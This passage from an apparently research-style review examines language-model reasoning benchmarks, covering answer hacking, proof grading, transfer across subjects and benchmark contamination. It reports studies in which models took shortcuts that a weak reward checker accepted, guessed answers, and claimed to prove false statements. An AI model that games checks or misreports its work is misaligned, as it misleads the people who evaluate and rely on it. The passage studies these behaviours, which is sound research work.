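A model could solve the earlier counting problem by checking each number from 1 to 100 and counting those divisible by 3 or 5. This proves that the answer is 47, even if the question was meant to test how to correct for double counting. For x³ + 2x = 33, finding x = 3 by trying values also becomes a proof once the model adds that the left side always increases with x, so no other real number can work.

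Ren and colleagues accept exhaustive search when it is an appropriate method, but one of their main examples of hacking is debatable. The question asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues object that this only shows that the candidate fits. But every whole number above 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes, so finding six primes with the right product proves the answer, even though the search avoided the intended number theory.

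Checking three small cases doesn't prove the answer to the problem about a round trip through 1,038 points, whereas the answer to the six primes problem is sound even though the model reached it in an unintended way. A hack rate that includes both examples combines unsupported answers with sound ones. Someone who needs the six primes has no reason to care how the model found them. A researcher who wants to measure skill in number theory does, but could fix the question instead of faulting the model, for example by choosing primes too far apart for a local search.

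### Rewards that check only the answer

Ren and colleagues suspect that training encourages shortcuts, because if a model is rewarded whenever its final answer matches the key, guessing and checking is always better than giving up. They didn't train any models to test this conjecture.

Helff and colleagues ran a training experiment on a different kind of task. A model reads descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound and others westbound, and must write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The model can take a shortcut by listing the eastbound trains by name. A checker that tests only whether the output labels these trains correctly will accept the list.

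A stricter checker renames all the trains and cars, keeps their colours and other properties, and tests the same output again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because the names in it no longer exist.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each, changing only the checker that decided the reward. They scored each copy's outputs with both checkers throughout training.

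When the labels-only checker supplied the reward, the model copy's two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the labels-only score kept rising while the stricter score levelled off. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum of 10, so this copy had learned the shortcut. The copy trained with the stricter checker showed almost no gap.

This is good evidence that training with a weak checker can lead a model to take shortcuts, though it comes from one pair of runs with a small model on one type of puzzle. Helff and colleagues also tested released models on 1,000 of these puzzles. GPT-5 nano used the shortcut on 368 of them. GPT-5 mini used it on 0 at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. Models that they classified as not having had this kind of training never used it. But Olmo 3 32B, which had such training, never used it either, and they only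 presumed how OpenAI's models were trained.

Fixing the reward is harder when the answer is a number. Renaming the trains exposes the list because the list and the rule are different outputs. But in the odd-numbers problem, a guess and a proof both end in 2,500, so a developer who wants to reward the proof has to grade the steps.

More training doesn't always increase hacking. Ren and colleagues compared successive versions of three model families, using one outside judge for each. The hack rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 and 3.1. Claude Opus fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8.

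### From final answers to proofs

In early 2025, models that did well on AIME could rarely write proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs. Two experts graded each solution. The best model, the May version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 out of 42 points (30%), and seven of the others scored below 5%.

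Some of the mistakes looked like habits from final-answer problems. Models often extended a pattern from small cases to all cases. One problem asked for all positive integers k with a certain property. The model QwQ correctly concluded that they were the even numbers, but then wrote that the problem required a boxed answer and boxed the number 2. The models also almost always reported that they had solved the problem, whether or not they had.

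By the following year, the strongest models had largely closed this gap. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, compared with 97% on that year's AIME. Language models graded the solutions first, and people then reviewed every one.

The same study shows that final-answer scores can still hide large differences:

| Model | Final-answer problems | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements it didn't claim to prove |
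|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on final answers but 21 points worse on proofs. Such comparisons between models are unreliable with only six USAMO problems, and the columns use different problems. The last column comes from 87 research claims that the researchers altered to make them false. Most models usually claimed to prove these false claims, and an ordinary final-answer question can't reveal that failure.

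### Research problems

The First Proof project tests models on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for four systems on ten problems. At least two expert referees read each solution. For seven problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system solved six or seven problems, depending on borderline cases, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five.

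The referees found that solutions often covered routine steps in detail and skipped over the hardest ones. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contained no such theorem. If the question had only asked whether the statement was true, the model would have been marked correct.

Abouzaid told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". That difficulty helps explain why most benchmarks still grade short answers.

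In October, First Proof (2026) reported on ten new problems. ProofCouncil, a system that coordinates several models, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. Together, the systems tested solved all ten. Wrong solutions could now receive negative scores, while a blank submission received zero (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). Anthropic's system, Siege, solved three problems and submitted nothing for five others (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026).

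AI systems have also proved results that no one had proved before. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 release of results on 372 open problems, of which 63% were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. For 42% of the results, OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Most of the results needed a general argument. Only 21% were counterexamples, which settle a question on their own and which a model can sometimes find by search.

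### What proofs reveal about short answers

These results show that the strongest models can now write rigorous proofs, which most models in early 2025 could not. They don't show that a model reasons this way when it only has to give a number, and it may guess instead. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the USAMO proofs, yet Ren and colleagues' panel judged 21% of its correct short answers to be hacked. The two tests used different problems and settings, and some of the panel's judgments were probably wrong.

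Strong final-answer scores also don't guarantee that a model can write proofs. In Ren and colleagues' study, Kimi K3 answered 46.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 19.6%, and the panel found few hacks among Kimi K3's correct answers. But a system built on Kimi K3 solved none of the October problems, and First Proof's reviewers considered it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro. This comparison is rough because GPT-5.2 Pro uses more computing power than the GPT-5.2 model in Ren and colleagues' study, and the software around Kimi K3 may have lowered its performance.

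Even a correct proof reveals little about how the model found it. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI released summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 problems. The model may have guessed a result from small cases and proved it later, as mathematicians often do. Readers can still verify the theorem by checking the proof. But when the answer is only a number, they have nothing to check except the trace, which may leave out how the model reached the answer.

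## Do findings from mathematics and science hold in other subjects?

Some findings carry over to other subjects, but not reliably. Writing out its reasoning helps a model most when a question needs calculation. Training on mathematics can improve a model's answers in other subjects, but this depends on the training method. Many comparisons between subjects also change the answer format, so they can't show whether the subject or the format caused the difference.

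### Where written reasoning helped in 2024

Before reasoning models were common, researchers often told ordinary models to think step by step and expected this to help with any kind of reasoning. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested this expectation by searching 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found 110 that compared step-by-step answers with immediate ones, and sorted the 1,218 comparisons in those papers by type of task.

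Reasoning step by step raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as following an algorithm), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average score was 56.8 with step-by-step reasoning and 56.1 without it. The researchers then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern.

Subject and format are partly confounded in these results. GSM8K and MATH have no answer options, but most of the non-mathematical datasets do, and lucky guesses on those datasets leave less room for reasoning to improve accuracy.

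Sprague and colleagues looked at two datasets without answer options. Reasoning gave no overall gain on the one with short factual answers, and having the model plan first gave only a small gain on the one with long written answers. They concluded that format matters little. But the second dataset includes mathematics, where they would normally expect a large gain, so the small gain could also mean that format does matter. The comparison is also hard to interpret because a long answer written without planning first can already contain some reasoning.

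The MMLU result is better controlled, because every question has four options. "To CoT or not to CoT?" splits the questions by whether the question or the model's response contains an equals sign. Questions with one accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from reasoning. An equals sign indicates calculation rather than subject, since an economics question about interest may have one and a geometry question may not. The finding is therefore that written reasoning helps when the model has something to calculate.

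Another experiment suggests why. In the earlier counting problem, the plan is to add the number of multiples of 3 to the number of multiples of 5, then subtract the number of multiples of both. Carrying it out means finding those three counts and calculating 47. Sprague and colleagues had models write such plans as programs or logical formulas. The models then answered immediately, worked through the plan step by step, or passed it to software that could solve it. Having a plan didn't account for most of the gain. Working through the steps helped much more, and using the software usually helped more still. A question about whether a remark was meant as an insult has no comparable steps to carry out.

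There were exceptions. Ten of the 14 models gained on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions designed to need several steps of reasoning, and six gained on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries.

### Reasoning about other people's beliefs

These models were not trained to write long traces, so reasoning models might have done better outside mathematics. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested this on theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe, want or feel. They compared five reasoning models with four others on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

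HiToM's stories are about characters who move objects. In one, Sophia puts a pepper in a blue bottle and leaves the room. Lily moves it to a green pantry and leaves, Lucas leaves, and then Alexander moves it to a blue suitcase. A zero-order question asks where the pepper really is (the suitcase). A first-order question might ask where Sophia thinks it is (the bottle). A second-order question might ask where Lucas thinks Sophia thinks it is. HiToM's questions go up to the fourth order and can have 15 options.

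The other two benchmarks are less like puzzles. ToMATO has questions about what speakers in a conversation believe or feel, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states, including desires and intentions.

| Model | Reasoning model? | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 60.7% | 82.2% | 79.7% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 54.7% | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| o3 | Yes | 74.7% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
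| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 69.4% | 78.2% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 54.9% | 74.9% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 55.8% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | Yes | 48.1% | 64.8% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 58.6% | 73.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | Yes | 68.0% | 71.4% | 77.5% |

Reasoning models did worse than non-reasoning models from the same family in every comparison on ToMATO, but better in every comparison on ToMBench. On HiToM, they did worse in three of the five comparisons. All three benchmarks test theory of mind with multiple-choice questions, so neither the subject nor the presence of answer options can explain why the results differ.

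The largest losses were on questions about nested beliefs. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 98.8% on HiToM's zero-order questions to 19.6% on its fourth-order ones, while DeepSeek-V3 fell only from 97.9% to 60.8%.

### Does longer reasoning hurt?

Gong and colleagues found that wrong answers on HiToM tended to come with long responses. DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered in responses of around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. When the researchers raised o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, its HiToM score fell from 83.8% to 69.3%, but its scores on the other two benchmarks changed little. When they stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%.

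The paper concludes that long deliberation harms reasoning about complex beliefs, but its experiments limited each response to 2,048 tokens where the model allowed it. English text averages about four characters per token, so the limit is roughly 8,000 characters, close to the length at which DeepSeek-R1's errors begin to cluster. A model that reached the limit before answering would have lost the mark, even if its reasoning was correct up to that point.

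The limit could explain the other results too. Making a model answer at 1,500 tokens would help if it would otherwise give no answer, and higher effort would make it reach the limit sooner. The experiment therefore doesn't show that extra reasoning made the models change correct beliefs into wrong ones. Repeating it with a much higher limit would help separate the two explanations.

Moderate reasoning also seemed to help DeepSeek-V3, whose HiToM score rose from 66.5% to 72.3% when it was told to think step by step. However, its score without this instruction is 69.4% in the study's main results, so the gain may be about 3 points instead of 6.

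### Do the options mislead the models?

Gong and colleagues then removed the answer options from HiToM. The answers are objects or places named in the stories, so free-form answers are easy to grade. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 62.9% with reasoning on, but fell from 55.7% to 51.0% with reasoning off. The reasoning models' results are the opposite of those of Raman and colleagues, whose models scored much higher with options.

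The proposed explanation is that the models match the text to the options instead of working through the story. For example, a model asked where Sophia thinks the pepper is might match the option "green pantry" to the part of the story where Lily put the pepper there, and choose it without checking whether Sophia was still in the room. In two traces that the study compares, the model jumped between candidate answers when it was given options and followed the events in order when it wasn't.

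The large change in scores is weak evidence for this explanation. A model that reviews 15 options writes more, so removing the options may have let more responses finish within the limit. This would also explain why Qwen3-8B gained only with reasoning on.

The researchers also tried the reason-first format, which improved scores on HiToM. But their method cut off the reasoning when the model had written "wait" too often, so the improvement may not have come only from the order of the steps.

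The same method didn't help on ToMATO or ToMBench, where many answers can be reasonable. One ToMBench question asks why a girl smiles at another while they watch children play. Without the options, the model's explanation was that the girls might be agreeing to go to the park. One option was that the first girl wanted to suggest making new friends together. Nothing in the scene rules out the park, so the model needed the options to identify which explanations to compare.

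Gong and colleagues conclude that multiple choice helps formal reasoning and hurts theory of mind. They tested only the effect on theory of mind, and only on HiToM. For the effect on formal reasoning, they cite Raman and colleagues, who used different models, questions and settings.

HiToM is also arguably the most formal of the three benchmarks, because most of its answers follow from a fixed rule about who was in the room. Its zero-order questions allow a partial comparison, since they use the same kind of story but don't ask about beliefs. DeepSeek-R1 answered almost all of them correctly when given answer options, so a long list of options didn't by itself stop it from following a story. Higher-order questions add both beliefs and extra steps. If the options were harmful there, either addition could be the reason.

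### How well does one science test predict another?

Findings may not carry over even within science. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined ten benchmarks into a collection called SciREAS. It covers subjects from physics to medicine, with multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and other formats. From 111 candidate sets of questions, they kept the 75 that needed both subject knowledge and several steps of reasoning. They then sampled from the largest sets, which left 15,567 questions.

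Models that did well on GPQA also tended to do well on SuperGPQA, which is also multiple-choice. GPQA scores were less predictive of scores on SciRIFF and SciEval, which include free-form and fill-in questions. The difference in format might explain this, but the subject, task and grading changed too. SciRIFF questions require models to read scientific papers, and the study graded some of the answers with a language model.

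The overall correlations also hide large differences between individual models. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within a point of each other on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. But o3 was more than 10 points behind on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems in mathematics and physics, and ahead on LabBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology.

SciREAS also supports the 2024 finding about calculation. A larger reasoning budget helped newer models more on questions that contained numbers than on those that didn't. The researchers also collected the questions that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at low reasoning effort and right at high effort. Of these 1,260 questions, 93% contained numbers, compared with about 64% of the questions they classified in the full collection. The presence of a number is only a rough sign that a question requires calculation,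 since a question that mentions a patient's age would count.

### Separating knowledge from reasoning

A model can fail a science question because it doesn't know a fact or because it can't use it. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues took a strong model's reasoning trace, used DeepSeek-R1 to extract general facts from it, and gave those facts to a weaker model along with the question. They reasoned that if the facts alone raised the weaker model's score, missing knowledge was the bottleneck.

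On GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.3% by itself and 47.2% when given facts from DeepSeek-R1's traces. A copy trained on mathematical reasoning scored 39.5% without these facts and 53.5% with them. The facts added 12 to 14 points, and the training added about 4 to 6.

But some of these "facts" contain the reasoning they were supposed to leave out. One GPQA question asks which structure plays no part in a proposed therapy and lists R-loops as an option. The facts from Qwen's own trace include the statement that the process doesn't involve R-loops, which amounts to an answer. DeepSeek-R1's list for the same question includes a similar statement.

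Li and colleagues checked facts from 100 traces by hand and found no leaked answers. They also found that Qwen didn't improve when they gave it facts from its own traces. But a model gains nothing from its own conclusions either, so this second check can't detect conclusions leaked from a stronger model. The 12-point gain is probably an upper limit on the effect of knowledge.

The answer format may make such leaks more likely. All three benchmarks in this experiment were multiple-choice, and a trace that judges each option in turn will contain statements about which ones fit. Facts taken from traces on free-form questions might contain fewer leaks.

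Using the same method, Li and colleagues found that facts from the traces of the mathematics-trained copy helped the original Qwen more than facts from Qwen's own traces did, by 4.6 points on MMLU-Pro and 2.7 on GPQA. Both models did about equally well when quizzed on these facts, so the researchers infer that the training made the model better at bringing up relevant facts it already knew. If so, training in mathematics could help in other subjects, although leaked conclusions could also account for part of the gain.

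### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this by training copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning traces, and another learned by reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
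|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

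Reinforcement learning raised every score in the table, though only slightly for medicine and instruction-following. Imitation raised the scores for mathematics, science and planning but lowered the rest. The researchers saw the same contrast among more than 20 existing models, though those also differed in other ways.

The planning result strongly affects the averages. Without it, the average for science, coding and medicine rose from 36.6% to 46.2% with reinforcement learning but only to 37.5% with imitation. The untrained model may also have scored as low as 10.7% on planning because it often failed to answer in the expected form, in which case part of the jump has little to do with planning.

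Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

transferability index = average relative gain on other tests ÷ average relative gain in mathematics × 100

A relative gain is the improvement divided by the original score, so the gain is more than 500% on the planning test and about 35% on the science test. For the science, coding, planning and medicine tests, the study reports an index of 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for imitation. Applying the formula to the scores in the table and the four separate mathematics scores instead gives about 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for imitation. Reinforcement learning's advantage is clear in the individual scores, but not in the index for these four tests.

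Imitation also changed how the model wrote outside mathematics. When asked to write a resignation email, the copy that had imitated traces inserted words such as "wait" and "alternatively", as if it were solving a problem. The other copy's word choices stayed much closer to the original model's. A reasoning style learned from mathematics can therefore carry over to tasks where it isn't useful.

In SciREAS, a newer study of imitation, Li and colleagues trained copies of two small models on traces from mathematics, from science and engineering, or from both. Training on mathematics alone raised Qwen's score on the whole collection from 37.1% to 42.0%, while training on science and engineering alone raised it to 40.5%. But many of the questions involve calculation, so training on mathematics may not have helped with the rest.

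On the 88 hard questions without numbers, training on mathematics raised Qwen's score only from 12.5% to 13.6%, or one extra correct answer. Training on science raised it to 23.9%, or ten extra correct answers. Llama gained no correct answers from training on mathematics and two from training on science. These results suggest that training on mathematics mostly helps with calculation, but 88 questions are too few to be sure.

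Neither study trained models on mathematics and then tested them on essays or advice. Most of their tests outside mathematics still had answers that a program could check.

### Professional work

Professional tasks differ from benchmark questions in many ways at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models must find relevant information and use tools, and people grade the results. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch* why benchmark scores may not predict performance on this kind of work. For example, benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for those benchmarks.

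In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on these tasks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives them similar scores of 164 and 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A month later, their successors also roughly tied on the index, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the tasks, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

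The 17-point difference shows that models that tie on benchmarks can perform very differently in other work. It is unclear whether open-ended answers caused the difference, because the subjects, tools, length and grading also changed. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the models in a different order on another set of professional tasks. It placed GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and biology, but found it weak at software engineering.

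That weakness fits Lee's finding that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. Programs can check answers in both fields, so a model that does well in one field with checkable answers may not do equally well in another.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Epoch's two rounds give mixed evidence, assuming that the tasks and standards stayed the same. OpenAI's newer model did better on the benchmark index but no better on the open-ended work, which is consistent with a growing gap. Anthropic's newer model improved on both, gaining 17 points on the open-ended work in a month.

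METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, also found that models were getting better at tasks that are hard to score. This is evidence that progress is not limited to tasks with checkable answers, but models could still be improving faster on those tasks. For example, if scores rose from 50% to 80% on checkable tasks and from 40% to 50% on open-ended ones, the gap would grow from 10 points to 30.

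### What changes along with the subject

Only some of these comparisons keep the answer format the same when the subject or type of task changes:

| Comparison | Subject or type of task | Answer format |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU questions with and without an equals sign | Changes | Same, four options |
| GSM8K and common-sense tests | Changes | Often changes from no options to options |
| HiToM with and without options | Same | Changes |
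| OlympiadBench and LabBench | Changes | Changes |
| Mathematics and other tests in Huan and colleagues | Changes | Changes for some tests |
| Epoch's benchmark index and its work tasks | Changes | Changes, along with tools, length and grading |

The CoT Encyclopedia experiment also compared subjects using only multiple-choice questions, so the best-controlled comparisons between subjects come from that format. They can't show whether a model reasons differently about law and physics when it has to write an essay on each.

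## How do leaked questions and wrong answer keys distort findings about reasoning?

Leaked questions make a model's reasoning look better than it is, because a model trained on a test question may reproduce the answer without reasoning. Wrong answer keys usually have the opposite effect, since a model can reason well and still be marked wrong.

Developers train language models on vast amounts of web text, including many benchmark questions. MMLU's questions came from free online sources, so many were on the web before the benchmark existed. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points to public code repositories that store benchmark problems with their official solutions, and says such material is notoriously hard to filter out.

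Short fixed answers are especially easy to memorise. Every copy of the question has the same answer, often a single letter or number, and remembering it is enough for full marks, whereas a model that only partly remembers a good essay still has to compose its own.

### What a model can remember

In the counting problem with the answer 47, a model could have memorised four different things:

| What it remembers | What it can do | What its trace might look like |
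|---|---|---|
| The question | Recite the question, but not answer it | An ordinary attempt, right or wrong |
| The letter B | Choose B, even if the options are in a new order | An argument for whatever is now at B |
| The number 47 | Answer correctly with or without options | A derivation that ends at 47 even if a step is wrong |
| A published solution | Reproduce 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 | A fluent, correct derivation that may fail if the numbers change |

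Shuffling the answer options shows whether a model has memorised the correct letter, but not whether it has memorised a number or solution. The reasoning trace may not show this either, because a model that has memorised the answer 47 can write a derivation that ends in 47, and a reader can't tell whether the derivation produced the answer.

Memorised answers can also distort the results of forced answering. A model that has seen a question before may give the right answer before its first reasoning step, and researchers may then wrongly conclude that the question was too easy to need reasoning. This could explain some of the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU questions. But many MMLU questions test facts, and a model that had learned those facts without seeing the questions would also answer early.

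### Finishing half a question

One test for contamination is to show a model the first part of a question and see whether it writes the rest word for word. Wu and colleagues did this with several mathematics benchmarks. One MATH-500 problem is to count the whole numbers n above 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, wrote a derivation and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

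The table shows how often two models completed a problem exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown 60% | Llama-3.1-8B, shown 60% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown 80% | Llama-3.1-8B, shown 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% | 55.4% | 4.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

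The version of LiveMathBench in the table and AIME 2025 both appeared after Qwen2.5, so the model can't have memorised them. It still completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 problems when given the first 80% of each, probably because the end of a problem is often predictable. The results for the first 60% are therefore better evidence of memorisation, and they leave little doubt that Qwen2.5 was trained on many of the MATH-500 questions.

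Qwen answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems correctly when shown only 60% of each one, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is weaker evidence that Qwen had memorised the answers than that it had seen the questions, because it could have reconstructed a question and then solved it in the normal way. Changing a number in the question would help to distinguish memorising from solving, because a model that relies on a memorised answer would tend to give the old one.

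Researchers can also search the web for a benchmark's questions, as Balepur and colleagues do with *BenchMarker*. A match shows that a question could have been in a model's training data, but doesn't show that the model memorized it.

### Random rewards that raised scores

Contamination matters most when it changes a conclusion about how models learn to reason. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correct answers. The first version of the paper by Shao and colleagues reports these gains on MATH-500:

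| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| An answer in the expected format | 13.8 |

If random rewards help almost as much as correct ones, a higher MATH-500 score after training is poor evidence that the model learned to reason from its rewards. The same training did little for models from other families, such as Llama.

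Random rewards can have a consistent effect because the training method limits, or "clips", how far an update can move each token's probability. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85 and a limit of 20%, which allows a range from 0.68 to 1.02. If random updates push the probability below 0.68, the method blocks further decreases but still allows increases. It would block further increases only above 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the net effect is to push the token's probability up. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the upward and downward effects roughly cancel out.

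Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Researchers disagree about which tendency raised the scores. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's tendency to reason in code without running it, which rose from 65% of responses to more than 90%. Wu and colleagues think the training helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

### Repeating the training on fresh problems

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues had a program generate arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems. When they rewarded correct answers, performance improved steadily and eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought small gains at best. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

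They conclude that contamination, not Qwen's skill in mathematics, explains the gains on MATH-500. But the new experiment also changed the type of problem and the reward. The answers were often long decimals that the model almost never got exactly right, so the researchers gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. The actual formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586 and the model gives 8,585.5, it earns about 0.75. Training on MATH-500-style problems gave no such partial credit. A habit like reasoning in code might also help with competition problems but not with long arithmetic.

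New competition problems would be a closer comparison. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025. This supports the contamination explanation, although AIME 2025 has few problems, and they are harder than those in MATH-500.

The prompt can also make gains from training look larger than they are. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, which marks the turns of a conversation, sharply lowered the untrained Qwen model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the score back to its level without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list *Spurious Rewards* among papers that understated the models' starting scores.

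*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, reports that a meaningless prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, with no training. If that figure is in percentage points, the gain is almost as large as the one from random rewards. This finding doesn't rule out contamination, because the prompt may have raised the score by helping the model recall answers.

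Later work hasn't settled the dispute. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the idea that such training makes Qwen retrieve stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards can help without contamination. Its experiments used training datasets that Qwen's developers don't list among their sources, but this guards only against leaked training problems. Leaked test questions could still raise the score, and the paper notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from MATH.

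*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation. Its training prompts contained random tokens instead of questions, along with an instruction to solve the maths problem. There were therefore no real problems that could have prompted the models to recall specific answers during training. With random rewards, the accuracy of a version of OLMo-2 on separate test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. But the instruction also told the model how to present its final answer, so part of the gain may come from learning that format.

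Random rewards can therefore bring out abilities that a model already has, and on a leaked benchmark those abilities may include recall. In the revised summary of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that such gains need not reflect any real improvement in capability. So a training method that has worked only with Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 needs testing on newer questions and other models.

### Replacing the correct option

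Contamination is harder to measure in subjects where researchers can't change the numbers in a question. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) replaced the correct option in every question with "None of the other answers", so that a model could no longer find the answer by recognising it. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93% across 16 models. Raman and colleagues made a similar change to test elimination.

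The detailed results come from the 2025 preprint, *None of the Others*. It covers 13,346 MMLU questions and about 950 from Spanish university entrance exams that had never been public. The drops are relative, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%. These results are for the English versions:

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, correct option replaced | Drop on MMLU | Drop on private exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
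| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% | 19% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78% | 30% | 62% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 72% | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% | 81% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 28% | 50% |

Relative drops can be misleading for weak models. Llama-2-7B had one of the smallest drops on MMLU, but only because it started at 40% and could hardly fall further without scoring below chance. The smallest drop in the study, 10% for DeepSeek-R1 70B, also depends on an oddly low starting score of 60% on the original exam questions in English, compared with 77% in Spanish.

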